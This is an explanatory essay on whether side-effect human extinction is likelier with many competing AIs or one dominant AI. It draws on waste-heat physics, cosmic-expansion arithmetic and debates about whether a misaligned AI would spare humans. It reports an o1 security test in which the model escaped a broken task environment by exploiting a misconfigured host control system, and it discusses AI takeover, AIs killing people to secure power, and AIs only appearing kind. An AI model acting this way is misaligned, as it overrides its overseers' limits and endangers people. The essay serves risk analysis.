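# Is human extinction more likely with many competing AIs or with one dominant AI?

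## What is being compared

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm, worry about side-effect extinction, the death of all humans as an unintended by-product of industry or conflict. People need tolerable temperatures, breathable air, water and farmland, while machines need electricity, metals and somewhere to shed heat. An industry that AI systems ran for their own purposes, without human workers or restraint, could grow until Earth was no longer habitable for people. The question is whether side-effect extinction is more likely when many AIs compete or when a single AI holds all the power.

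Nobody has observed either world. The literature consists mostly of arguments, invented scenarios and personal guesses at probabilities, plus a few better-supported calculations from physics and economics. Writers also use the same words for quite different things, so the definitions need care.

### One AI or many

A world with one power at the top is usually called a singleton, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

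The idea of a singleton is broad enough to include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no one else can thwart. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler, such as a population that has converged on the same values, or a moral code that everyone finds it worthwhile to follow and enforce. All of these can solve global coordination problems, for instance by stopping an arms race. A singleton need not be benevolent. The narrower case that matters here is a single dominant AI, meaning one AI or one tightly unified group of AIs that no other party can effectively oppose.

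*Multipolar Scenarios*, an Alignment Forum glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara, describes a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world. Taken literally, that includes the present day, so a narrower definition is more useful: in a multipolar world, several AIs or AI-run organisations hold power and none can overrule the rest. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, distinguishes an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can describe, from a "fully diluted" world with enormous numbers of AIs, which economics and evolution describe better.

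A competing AI economy is a multipolar world in which AI-run firms, states or agents race one another for resources and growth. Most of the worry about many AIs is about this kind of world. In other multipolar worlds, the members might trade under a common law or mostly leave one another alone.

### How industry could make Earth uninhabitable

Waste heat is the route with the best numbers. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and clean power does not remove the problem. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, treat the planet as a body that must radiate away whatever energy it takes in, which gives

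$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0} = \left(1 + \frac{4}{1-A}\,\frac{Q}{S}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

where $T_0$ is the present average surface temperature (288 kelvin), $Q$ the waste heat per square metre, $S$ the incoming sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and $A$ the share of it that the planet reflects (about 0.3). Today $Q$ is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible. Solving the formula for the three danger levels that Balbi and Lingam discuss gives the following.

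| Warming | Expected effect | Waste heat per square metre | Doublings from today | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Possible collapse of global biodiversity | about 20 W | 9 | about 630 |
| 12 K | Heat stress makes large areas unlivable for humans and most other mammals | about 42 W | 10 | about 700 |
| 42 K | The planet starts to lose its water | about 170 W | 12 | about 840 |

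The model is crude, and since it leaves out other changes to the climate, Balbi and Lingam think it understates the warming.

At 1% growth a year, this problem is centuries away. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a reason to expect faster growth. The number of workers now limits growth, because companies can build more machines but not more people. AI that could do humans' cognitive work could also operate robots, which would remove that limit. Using the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder calculated that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year with 2017 production methods. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again. Without burning fossil fuels, the economy would double closer to every two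 years. If energy use kept pace with output, the centuries in the table would shrink to one to three decades. This assumes that growth continues on the Earth's surface throughout, which is far from certain.

Land could run out before the heat became dangerous. Solar panels warm the planet less than reactors do for the same power, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. Kopparapu and colleagues (2024), in *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, estimate that covering all of Earth's land with panels would yield 804 terawatts. That is about 39 times what the world consumed in 2022, or a little over five doublings, and farming would fail well before panels covered the last field. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a scenario in which panels become more profitable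 than crops while pollution that does not harm machines builds up. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, adds drinking water and atmospheric oxygen to the things industry might use up. In space, a complete shell of solar collectors around the Sun would cut off Earth's sunlight if it lay inside Earth's orbit, and Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could persist only if the shell lay outside that orbit.

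### The two arguments

An AI without rivals might spare humans even if it cared about them only enough to devote a tiny share of its resources to them. Leaving them a livable place would delay its industrial growth a little, and no competitor would gain from the delay. Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), but lists an industrial race as one condition under which it fails. If several AIs compete and cannot coordinate, any one that spared humans might lose a substantial fraction of what it has. Critch grants that a single dominant AI could also cover the Earth with factories, but thinks this is more likely under competition, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest.

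The opposing argument is that if a single dominant AI doesn't care about people, no one could stop it. Among many AIs, some may be friendly, meaning they would spend substantial resources to keep humans alive. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, tentatively conclude that many AIs are safer for this reason, though they concede that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. Millidge adds that in a world of many AIs, a flawed early system soon has successors, whose makers can learn from its faults.

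Both arguments can be right, because one is about what an AI with given values can get away with and the other is about whose values influence the outcome. Which matters more depends partly on facts about AI and partly on a few choices that people often make without noticing.

### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

People who work on AI trade estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, for example, puts the odds of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" at 2.6%. (A misaligned AI is one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.)

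A measure that counts disempowerment along with extinction is sensible, but it is useless for this comparison. A single dominant AI with its own aims disempowers everyone by definition, so it does badly on that measure even if it keeps every human alive and well.

Mass death is also distinct from extinction. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power (a takeover), the chance of extinction is around 25%, but around 50% of living people die in expectation. The second figure is higher because it includes deaths in the 75% of takeovers that some people survive. Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die in those, which adds roughly 26 percentage points. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all humans, which excludes extinction through falling birth rates. Whether the difference between almost all and all matters morally is disputed.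 *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025) contrasts "equivalence" views, on which extinction is no worse than the deaths and suffering it involves, with "further-loss" views, on which the end of humanity is an additional loss.

An uninhabitable Earth would not guarantee extinction either. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little concern for humans might boil the oceans and still keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He counts an upload as survival if the person consents, or would be fine with it on reflection, and as death otherwise. This rule affects the comparison between many competing AIs and one dominant AI, because storing minds would take far fewer resources than protecting bodies. Counting uploads therefore makes human survival easier to achieve, which probably helps most in a race, where AIs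 can spare the fewest resources.

The time horizon matters for a similar reason. Greenblatt counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. A five-year horizon would rule out extinction from almost any industrial economy, since even one that doubles every year needs nine years to reach the mildest danger level in the table above. With no horizon, humanity's eventual extinction would count against every world. Three hundred years is long enough to include the effects of a slow industrial build-up.

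### Where the comparison starts

Some estimates start from the present. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) gives a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability and dies as a result. It gives a further 50% chance that humans survive that stage but gradually cede the Earth to a multipolar machine economy, and die from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict.

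Critch's figures of 50% and 35% each combine the chance that a type of world comes about with the chance that everyone in it then dies, so they don't show which type is more dangerous. Suppose that all of the 35% involves a single dominant AI and that such an AI arises in 40% of futures. Extinction then follows in about 88% of futures with one dominant AI (35 out of 40) and about 83% of futures with many AIs (50 out of 60). If a dominant AI arises in half of all futures instead, the rates become 70% and 100%, which makes many AIs more dangerous. The two categories also overlap. In the LessWrong discussion of the same essay, Critch describes a mixed case in which an early loss of control leads to extinction through industry.

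Greenblatt starts later, once misaligned AIs already have effectively all the power. This usefully leaves out the chance of reaching that point, but it also leaves out much of the case for many AIs. By then, no AI that faithfully serves human owners has any real power, and only AIs that happen to care about people are left to defend them. Greenblatt's definition of takeover also excludes power that AIs acquire by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deals. The 25% therefore might not cover a competing AI economy that grew out of ordinary commerce, which is the outcome that worries Critch.

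Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start in between, from a world that contains at least one strategic, power-seeking AI but has not yet lost control to it. The right starting point depends on the question. Someone deciding which world to aim for needs an estimate that starts today and includes how the expected number of AIs changes the odds of losing control. Millidge, for example, argues that developers who expect the first AI to win everything will cut corners on safety to get there first, whereas developers who expect many AIs can accept being a few months behind. Someone asking which world is deadlier after humans have lost control needs an estimate that starts at that point. The comparison is unreliable if the estimates for the two worlds have different starting points.

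### Holding the AIs' values equal

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein handle values well by assuming that any new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values in both worlds. The comparison is then between a single AI with a 10% chance of sharing those values and a large population in which about a tenth do. Any difference in risk therefore comes from the number of AIs rather than their values.

Many comparisons set a favorable version of one scenario against an unfavorable version of the other. Bostrom says his reasons for wanting a singleton apply to one "of a good type". A dominant AI of that type looks safer than the indifferent automated companies in Critch's scenarios, but only because it is assumed to be benign. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes the multipolar extreme as a diverse network of AIs and people who cooperate within shared institutions and norms. Such a network looks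 much safer than a single AI that cares about nothing human, because the description already assumes the cooperation that the other side doubts.

If the AIs' values are held equal across the two worlds, there is less to dispute. If no AI cares about humans and nobody pays it to act as if it did, fast industrial growth probably kills everyone in either world. If every AI cares a great deal, people have good prospects in both, setting aside the risk of war. The number of AIs matters most when they care only slightly about humans, or when some care and others don't.

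AIs that start out equal may not stay equal, though. Millidge describes the worry that competition would erode good values, as AIs that spend effort on human welfare lose ground to AIs that spend everything on expansion. Later AIs might also turn out better than the first ones, since their makers would have had practice. Both effects belong in the comparison as consequences of having many AIs, and each needs its own argument rather than being assumed in the description of the AIs being compared.

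### Worlds that fit neither box

Suppose several AIs reach a binding agreement, one that none of them can profitably break, to keep the Earth habitable. On Bostrom's broad definition they may well have become a singleton, because they can now solve their coordination problem. For this comparison, it is fairer to count their world as multipolar. If every group of rivals that managed to cooperate counted as a singleton, only the failures would count as multipolar, and one dominant AI would look safer just because of how the cases were classified. The world in this example is still multipolar, but it has stopped being a competing AI economy, at least on the matters that the agreement covers.

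The terms of the deal matter a lot. In the fastest of Critch's scenarios, three automated organisations avoid a war by dividing the Earth into sectors, but they keep racing to expand and fortify their own sectors as quickly as they can. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, includes a version in which the leading American AI joins forces with its Chinese rival and they split the world between them. Millidge counts that as a singleton, which seems right if the two have truly merged, but not if either could still gain by cheating the other.

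Copies of one model can fit either description. A million copies that pursue a single goal and trust one another are one dominant AI, however many computers they run on, but a million copies that work for rival companies are competitors. Even competing copies share whatever flaws their training left, so their values will tend to be good or bad together, and having many of them does little to raise the chance that some will be friendly.

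The last awkward case is a contest that ends with one winner. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first AI to reach strategic ability eliminates its rival if it can attack before the rival catches up and prepares a defence. People killed in that fight would have died in a multipolar world, even though only one AI survived, so their deaths belong to the transition and should be counted separately. This case may not be rare. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form some kind of singleton. If he is right, a world of many AIs is probably temporary, and the risk of side-effect extinction depends on who holds power during the few decades in which industry grows large enough to ruin the planet.

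## What it would cost to keep humans alive

To spare people, an AI civilisation as a whole would have to give up some share of everything it could ever use. A single competitor in a race may have to give up much more. The usual estimates of what AIs would give up assume they are already secure in power, so they leave out anything an AI might gain by killing people in order to win.

The matter and energy that people need would be a trivial part of what an AI would give up to keep them alive. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates that all living humans, at 100 watts each, use about 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output, and an AI that could travel between galaxies would have far more than one star. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach,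 containing between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. Giving humans a whole star permanently would therefore use at most a billionth of a trillionth of the reachable stars.

Guarding people would also take resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that surviving humans might build a second superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than watching them. One commenter replied that even several AI guards per person would use few resources compared with human bodies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also commented that he thought a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans very unlikely to cause serious trouble, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

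### Why delay costs more

The larger loss is time. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an increasing rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years. Most of the galaxies in well-known deep images from the Hubble telescope are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Relative to the galaxies, the limit moves inward by about one light year per year, so about three galaxies a year pass out of reach.

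An AI that keeps Earth livable has to limit heat and pollution, or pause while it moves people to safety. Either choice delays its first intergalactic spacecraft, so it can no longer reach the most distant galaxies that were once within range. Soares argues similarly that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere for fuel because the extra energy would speed up its expansion and let it reach a few more galaxies. Christiano thinks this gain is real but negligible compared with what the AI would lose through the delay from keeping Earth livable.

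Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans, and that keeping Earth livable would delay it by "more like a month than a year". If AI transformed the economy extremely suddenly, which Christiano finds implausible, the delay would be hours or days. Two years later, in notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt similarly estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would take well under a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

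Neither estimate comes from a detailed model. Christiano admitted he hadn't thought much about the question, and Greenblatt called the notes low-effort. Greenblatt also drew on earlier discussions, so the two estimates probably aren't independent evidence.

### Checking the figures

Ord's distances make it possible to check whether the delays and the shares fit together. The volume of the reachable universe grows with the cube of its radius, so a small change in the radius changes the volume by three times as much, proportionally. The yearly loss is

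$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3\,\Delta r}{r} = \frac{3 \times 1}{16.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. Multiplying that rounded figure by various delays gives the following.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Matching guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | about 1 trillionth | Greenblatt, uploads only; bottom of Christiano's range |
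| 1 month | 17 trillionths | Christiano and Greenblatt, roughly |
| 1 year | 200 trillionths | Greenblatt, very likely upper limit for keeping people physically alive |
| 5 years | 1 billionth | Top of Christiano's range |
| 100 years | 20 billionths | None |

The guesses are consistent with the physics. A month's delay would mean a loss of about one part in 60 billion, which is near the middle of Christiano's range on a logarithmic scale, and a year's delay would mean a loss of about one part in 5 billion. Even if both writers have underestimated the delay a thousandfold, so that it lasts 83 years, the loss would be about one part in 60 million.

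Slower spacecraft barely change the result. A ship that averages a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a tenth as far, but that distance also shrinks a tenth as fast, so the proportion lost each year stays the same. Ord finds that this holds above about 2% of light speed. Below that, the result depends on which galaxies are nearby.

Stars also burn fuel while an AI waits. If starlight were the only source of energy, a year's delay would waste about a ten-billionth of the output of a star that shines for ten billion years, the same order of magnitude as the loss from expansion. Ord expects this loss to matter less, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and an advanced civilisation might find ways to use some of the rest.

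Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives a compatible but rougher estimate. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom reckons that cutting the risk of never colonising space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This implies that each year of delay loses less than a billionth of the value of colonising space.

All this assumes that cosmic expansion keeps accelerating roughly as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and a delay would put none of them permanently out of reach. If the acceleration grew much stronger, expansion could tear the universe apart in a finite time, and a delay would lose more.

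A tiny share can still be a huge amount. A month's loss is equivalent to between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion stars. Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the proportion lost is what counts for humanity's own plans. Whether an AI would accept the loss to keep humans alive depends heavily on whether it would see it the same way.

### How long the delay might be

The yearly loss rests on well-tested physics, but the length of the delay is guesswork. Some simple arithmetic about growth suggests why it could be short. Suppose that an economy doubles every $T$ years and permanently sets aside a fixed amount of capacity for humans, equal to a share $s$ of what it has at the time. The rest keeps growing at full speed, so the economy falls behind by

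$$\text{delay} = T \log_2 \frac{1}{1-s}$$

Giving up half of all industry delays growth by one doubling time, which is a year at the growth rate that Binder calculated for a fully automated economy. Giving up 6% delays it by about a month.

If crops turn about 1% of light into food, feeding everyone under lamps would take around 80 terawatts, or four times the world's present energy use. If people needed the lamps once the economy was using about 800 terawatts, or 40 times today's total, the lamps would take a tenth of the supply, and the delay would be about eight weeks. If people could farm outdoors until waste heat made large areas unlivable, industry would by then be more than 25 times larger than in the first case, and the delay would be about two days.

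These figures cover only the power needed for food. Building shelters and moving eight billion people into them would take longer, and growth might be slower than Binder expects. Still, the figures make a delay of weeks or months look reasonable, while a delay of centuries would require an obstacle that nobody has described.

### Ways to preserve humans

Of the options Greenblatt ranks, leaving Earth intact would require the most from the AI, which would have to do more of its building in space, using the Moon, Mercury or asteroids. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that this would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one, which keeps the loss below a billionth. By the time waste heat became dangerous, an AI would have hundreds of times today's industry to help it start building in space, though farmland could run short sooner.

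Earth would also need sunlight later on. *Welfare biology and AI* describes Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's design for a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, built from Mercury within decades. If the swarm left no gap for sunlight to reach Earth, plants would stop growing and the surface would freeze. By Yudkowsky's figures, leaving a gap would give up 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. A two-year delay would lose a similar fraction of billions of galaxies, so for an AI that expands beyond the solar system, the sunlight lost through the gap would be negligible.

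An AI would give up less by sheltering people on a ruined Earth. Greenblatt suggests that it could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause where necessary while it brought people inside, and then resume expanding. That would probably take less than a month.

Greenblatt's ranking leaves out moving people off the planet. The energy needed is manageable. Lifting everyone out of Earth's gravity, along with 100 times their weight in equipment, would take at least two days' energy output from an economy large enough to overheat the planet, and several times that with inefficient rockets. The AI would also have to build habitats before Earth became unlivable, so moving people probably takes more resources than sheltering them where they are. It could still sacrifice fewer resources than leaving Earth intact, because the AI could then use the whole planet.

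Scanning people's brains and storing the results would take the fewest resources, but perhaps not by much. Giving up one trillionth of its resources would allow the AI a delay of only about two days, in which it would have to scan eight billion people. Greenblatt says in the discussion that the delays for scanning and sheltering seem comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower figure for uploads in the notes. If the delays are similar, an AI willing to accept the delay for uploads could usually keep people's bodies alive as well.

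The first three options clearly count as survival, however grim a shelter might be. Greenblatt's rule for uploads is more contentious because it can count people uploaded without their consent as survivors. One critic in the discussion objected that most people, given their present beliefs, would see this as closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt replied that counting such cases as death would make little difference to the estimates, because keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources.

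A person who is scanned but never run as an upload counts as dead. Greenblatt thinks this would rarely happen, since running some uploads would take so few resources that any motive to do it would be enough. Humans whom an AI later creates from scratch don't count as survivors, because they are not a continuation of anyone now alive.

### What would break the estimate

Keeping humans alive requires only a small sacrifice if the AI is patient. An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year, meaning it values next year's resources 1% less than this year's, would lose about one part in 1,200 of their value from a month's delay. That is about 50 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. Greenblatt warns that a slight motive to save humans might not be enough if the AI lost much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. To keep the loss to about that level, the AI would need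 an annual discount rate of about 0.001%. This is extraordinarily patient compared with human businesses, which commonly discount by several percent a year.

Impatience therefore seems to me a serious weakness in the estimate, though it has a partial offset.

Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would have more reason to accept deals with humans and less reason to seize power, since much of the benefit of seizing it would come late.

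An AI might also want Earth in particular. Christiano gives the example of one that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre. For such an AI, leaving Earth intact would mean giving up most of what it wants, and distant galaxies wouldn't make up for that. It could still move people elsewhere or store them using few resources. Sparing Earth would also be a real sacrifice for an AI that never left the solar system and wanted rock and metal, because Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets.

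Keeping humans alive could also take a larger share of an AI's resources early on. A billionth is a share of what an AI might own in the distant future, but at the start everything it has is on Earth. An economy of today's size could not feed everyone with crops grown under lamps, and one that damaged farmland or the air before it could build shelters might have to stop growing altogether to keep people alive. A patient AI with no rivals could pause for several years and lose about a billionth of its eventual resources. An AI that needed its factories immediately, to survive or to win a war, could lose far more from the same pause.

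## Whether one dominant AI would pay

A single dominant AI loses little by being slow. If it leaves an asteroid alone for a month while it moves people into shelters, it can still use the asteroid afterwards, because nobody else will have taken it. The only permanent loss is about 17 trillionths of the galaxies within reach. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano explained that moving a couple of days faster barely increases what a whole society ends up with, but can win one member of that society a much larger share. An AI that owns everything is in the same position as the whole society, so it gains little by hurrying.

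A dominant AI could therefore keep humans alive even if it cared about them only slightly, enough to give up perhaps a billionth of its resources. Competition would not remove this concern, because no more ruthless AI could outgrow the dominant one. But being free to wait would not give the AI a reason to do so, and its preferences alone would decide the outcome for everybody.

### An AI that does not care at all

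Soares's essay argues that an AI with no feelings towards humans either way could still have reason to consume Earth's biosphere. The solar system offers much more elsewhere, but the AI can take the Sun, the asteroids and the biosphere, provided that each yields more energy than the AI uses to collect it. Quoting a figure from memory, Soares suggests that burning a square metre of living things releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That isn't much, but an indifferent AI has no reason to forgo it.

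Being useful wouldn't protect people for long either. An AI with good enough technology could take a human trading partner apart and build a better one from the same atoms. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and Soares thinks the remaining ones survive because some people enjoy having them around.

Few of Soares's critics dispute this part. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep humans alive. Christiano agrees that this could happen, though he finds a ruined climate a more plausible cause of death than a shell around the Sun. But he considers three other causes of extinction more likely than complete indifference: a war between AIs, AIs killing people because they are too weak to take power safely otherwise, and AIs wanting something other than as many resources as possible. The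 first two don't apply to a dominant AI that is already secure, but it could still be completely indifferent to humans or want something incompatible with their survival.

### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight responds to people who think the solar system's size will keep Earth safe. The share of the Sun's output that Earth needs is equivalent to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault does not give $77 to anyone who asks just because he would never miss it. A month's delay would be equivalent to about $3.

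Selling something to the AI doesn't help much. A seller can get $77 for a biscuit only from a buyer who values it that highly and can't find it cheaper elsewhere. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky points out that the law assumes both countries survive. It doesn't show that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the other's land, and it didn't protect Native Americans when Europeans arrived.

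Commenters objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times as much as $77. Yudkowsky's essay already allows for this. Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit, and whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. The analogy therefore shows that an AI would need some motive to spare people, even if doing so took few of its resources. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone, but it doesn't address Christiano's question, which is whether an AI would have a slight motive to spare people.

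The analogy is also a little unfair to humans, who would be asking to keep something they already have. An AI can ignore an endless list of good causes, but it has to decide what happens to the people living on the planet it is about to dig up. One commenter replied, in the voice of a future AI, that every superseded generation of AI could make a similar claim. Perhaps so, but the AI could meet about 600 million claims, each as small as a month's delay, with 1% of its resources.

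Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would want all of the sunlight. His example is a 2024 security test of o1, an OpenAI model. The model had to break into a server and retrieve a piece of secret text, but the server failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a badly configured control system on the host machine, and used it to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the text. Developers train for this sort of persistence because it solves hard problems, so Yudkowsky expects at least some superintelligences to keep going until they have used everything. That is plausible, but a very persistent AI could still care slightly about human survival and pursue that goal persistently too.

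### Fixed shares and fixed prices

Greenblatt's critics raised a better objection, which is that an AI could care slightly about humans without being willing to give up a slight share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

The difference is easy to state. Suppose that keeping humans alive loses a fraction $f$ of the $N$ stars that an AI could reach. An AI that reserves a fixed share $w$ of whatever it owns for human survival, and an AI that values human survival as much as some fixed number of stars $k$, will spare people under different conditions:

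$$\text{fixed share: } w > f \qquad\qquad \text{fixed value: } k > fN$$

To accept a month's delay, the first AI needs only a $w$ above 17 trillionths, however large the universe is. The second AI must value human survival at between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion stars, or roughly 2 to 200 stars per living person.

An AI with only a slight preference for keeping humans alive might not delay its industry long enough to spare them. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes gave the example of an AI that loses one point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Eight billion deaths would matter to this AI as much as eight million stars, so it would accept a delay of about 20 minutes at most, although the commenter thought it would slow its industry to avoid killing people.

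Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means the first kind, and that people often have it. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. One critic agreed that humans behave like this, and that a mind made of several bargaining parts might too, but thought it a poor description of AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. Another thought a superintelligence would get rid of this insensitivity to scale because it interferes with doing other things well.

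Nobody has settled whether one dominant AI would give up resources to keep humans alive, and this may matter more than whether AIs care about people at all. An AI could prefer a world with humans in it and still decide that keeping them wasn't worth giving up billions of stars.

### Why an AI might care slightly

Christiano bases his case for slight kindness on humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. By kindness he means giving some weight to what weak creatures want because they exist and want it. Humans kill cows when they benefit from it, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. He thinks humanity as a whole would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures were around.

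A trillionth of the world's resources is about $100 a year. He argues that most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. On the same scale, a month's delay would come to about $1,700 a year.

Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to Christiano about 90% confident that an AI would not use even a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, and Christiano saw no good reason to be so sure of that. Evolution and machine learning both produce messy minds with many separate wants, and having more wants makes it more likely that one of them is kind. Selection would hardly act against a want that uses so few resources. Training might even encourage it, since developers reward AIs for treating people well, or at least for appearing to, and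 train them to imitate humans, many of whom are kind.

Yudkowsky's reply, as Christiano summarises it, is that humans became kind through a series of accidents, and that an AI's history would be different. Early humans needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of who was related to whom, and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano thinks this list counts against Yudkowsky. If ten separate accidents each made humans a bit kinder, then kindness has many possible causes, and some of them will probably have affected other minds too.

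Christiano did find one objection compelling. Evolution shaped humans when they weren't intelligent enough to recognize when kindness put them at a disadvantage, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. Enough training on tasks where kindness is a handicap would remove it. How often that happens depends on what companies train AIs to do.

Humans are also a worrying example, because they spend something on animal welfare but vastly more on eating animals. A kind motive can exist and still be outweighed. This fits Christiano's claim, since people get a real benefit from meat, while a secure AI would gain almost nothing by killing humans. The argument therefore works only while that gain stays tiny.

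One species is too small a sample to support much confidence in either direction. Christiano says the objections might lower the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but not to nearly zero, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

### Caring about the right thing

Soares's main reply is that most ways of caring about humans would not do them much good. An AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, and only the most careful wishers would survive. Or it might care about something that resembles humans and build an improved version, which Soares counts as killing the originals. If people met a young alien species, he suspects, they would want to teach it about friendship rather than give it what it asked for.

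Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound much harder than it is. If someone tries to help creatures that can talk, and learns that they consider the help no better than murder, the helper will usually try something else. Helpers who don't trust themselves can leave the creatures alone. By the end of the exchange, Soares thought it somewhat more likely that a random unfriendly AI would keep existing people and warp them, rather than kill them.

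Yudkowsky and Soares give two answers to the argument from slight concern in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They doubt that an AI would pick up a preference from every idea in its training data, a habit they think may be peculiar to humans and their tribal past. They add that if an AI did pick up a small preference for "free people getting what they want", its other preferences would distort it.

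The supplement then lists ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant any wish, including a wish for human extinction. It might keep people apart and let them ruin their minds, or build them a small world that satisfies their cruelty as well as their love. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, steer its development towards something twisted, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them instead of for humans. It might move everyone into a simulation that the first person to master it would rule permanently.

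Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations rather than predictions. The cases are good reasons to doubt that slight concern would lead to a wonderful future, but weaker reasons to expect extinction. Humanity would almost certainly die out after the fatal wish, and probably in the nematodes' paradise. In most of the other cases some people would live on, though often miserably. In the rest, whether humanity survived would depend on how much the AI altered people. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if an AI changes them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, so by his definition an AI that rewired everybody in this way would have caused extinction.

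An AI might also alter humans if, as some people hope, it protected them as humans protect nature. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the same supplement, points out that conservation is selective. People campaign for pandas but let the giant earwig disappear. Given the technology, many would change the parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, or at least make them supply an anaesthetic. An AI might likewise want to preserve humans, but without loneliness, or without music. Humans, unlike parasites, can object, but whether their objections mattered would depend on whether the AI cared about what people want or only about having people of some kind.

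The concern would also have to survive the AI's thinking. Oliver Habryka, who joined the debate between Christiano and Soares, expects long reflection to undermine ideas such as "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents", much as it undermined many people's concern for what the gods want. A more thoughtful AI might see no reason to favour existing creatures over better ones it could create. Another participant replied that an AI with some kindness would foresee this and steer its own development away from results it now finds horrifying. That reply assumes that the AI can predict where its thinking will lead, which humans are not especially good at.

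### Payment from elsewhere

An AI with no kindness might still keep people alive if it expected a reward. The reward might come from aliens who value humans, if the AI ever met them, or from a civilisation that was simulating the AI's takeover. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces the simulation idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and notes that it appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". A civilisation that had made its own AI safe could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, then reward those that treat their humans well. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would therefore have a reason to treat humans well. In a more abstract version, called acausal trade, two parties that can never communicate each predict what the other would do and keep to a bargain on that basis.

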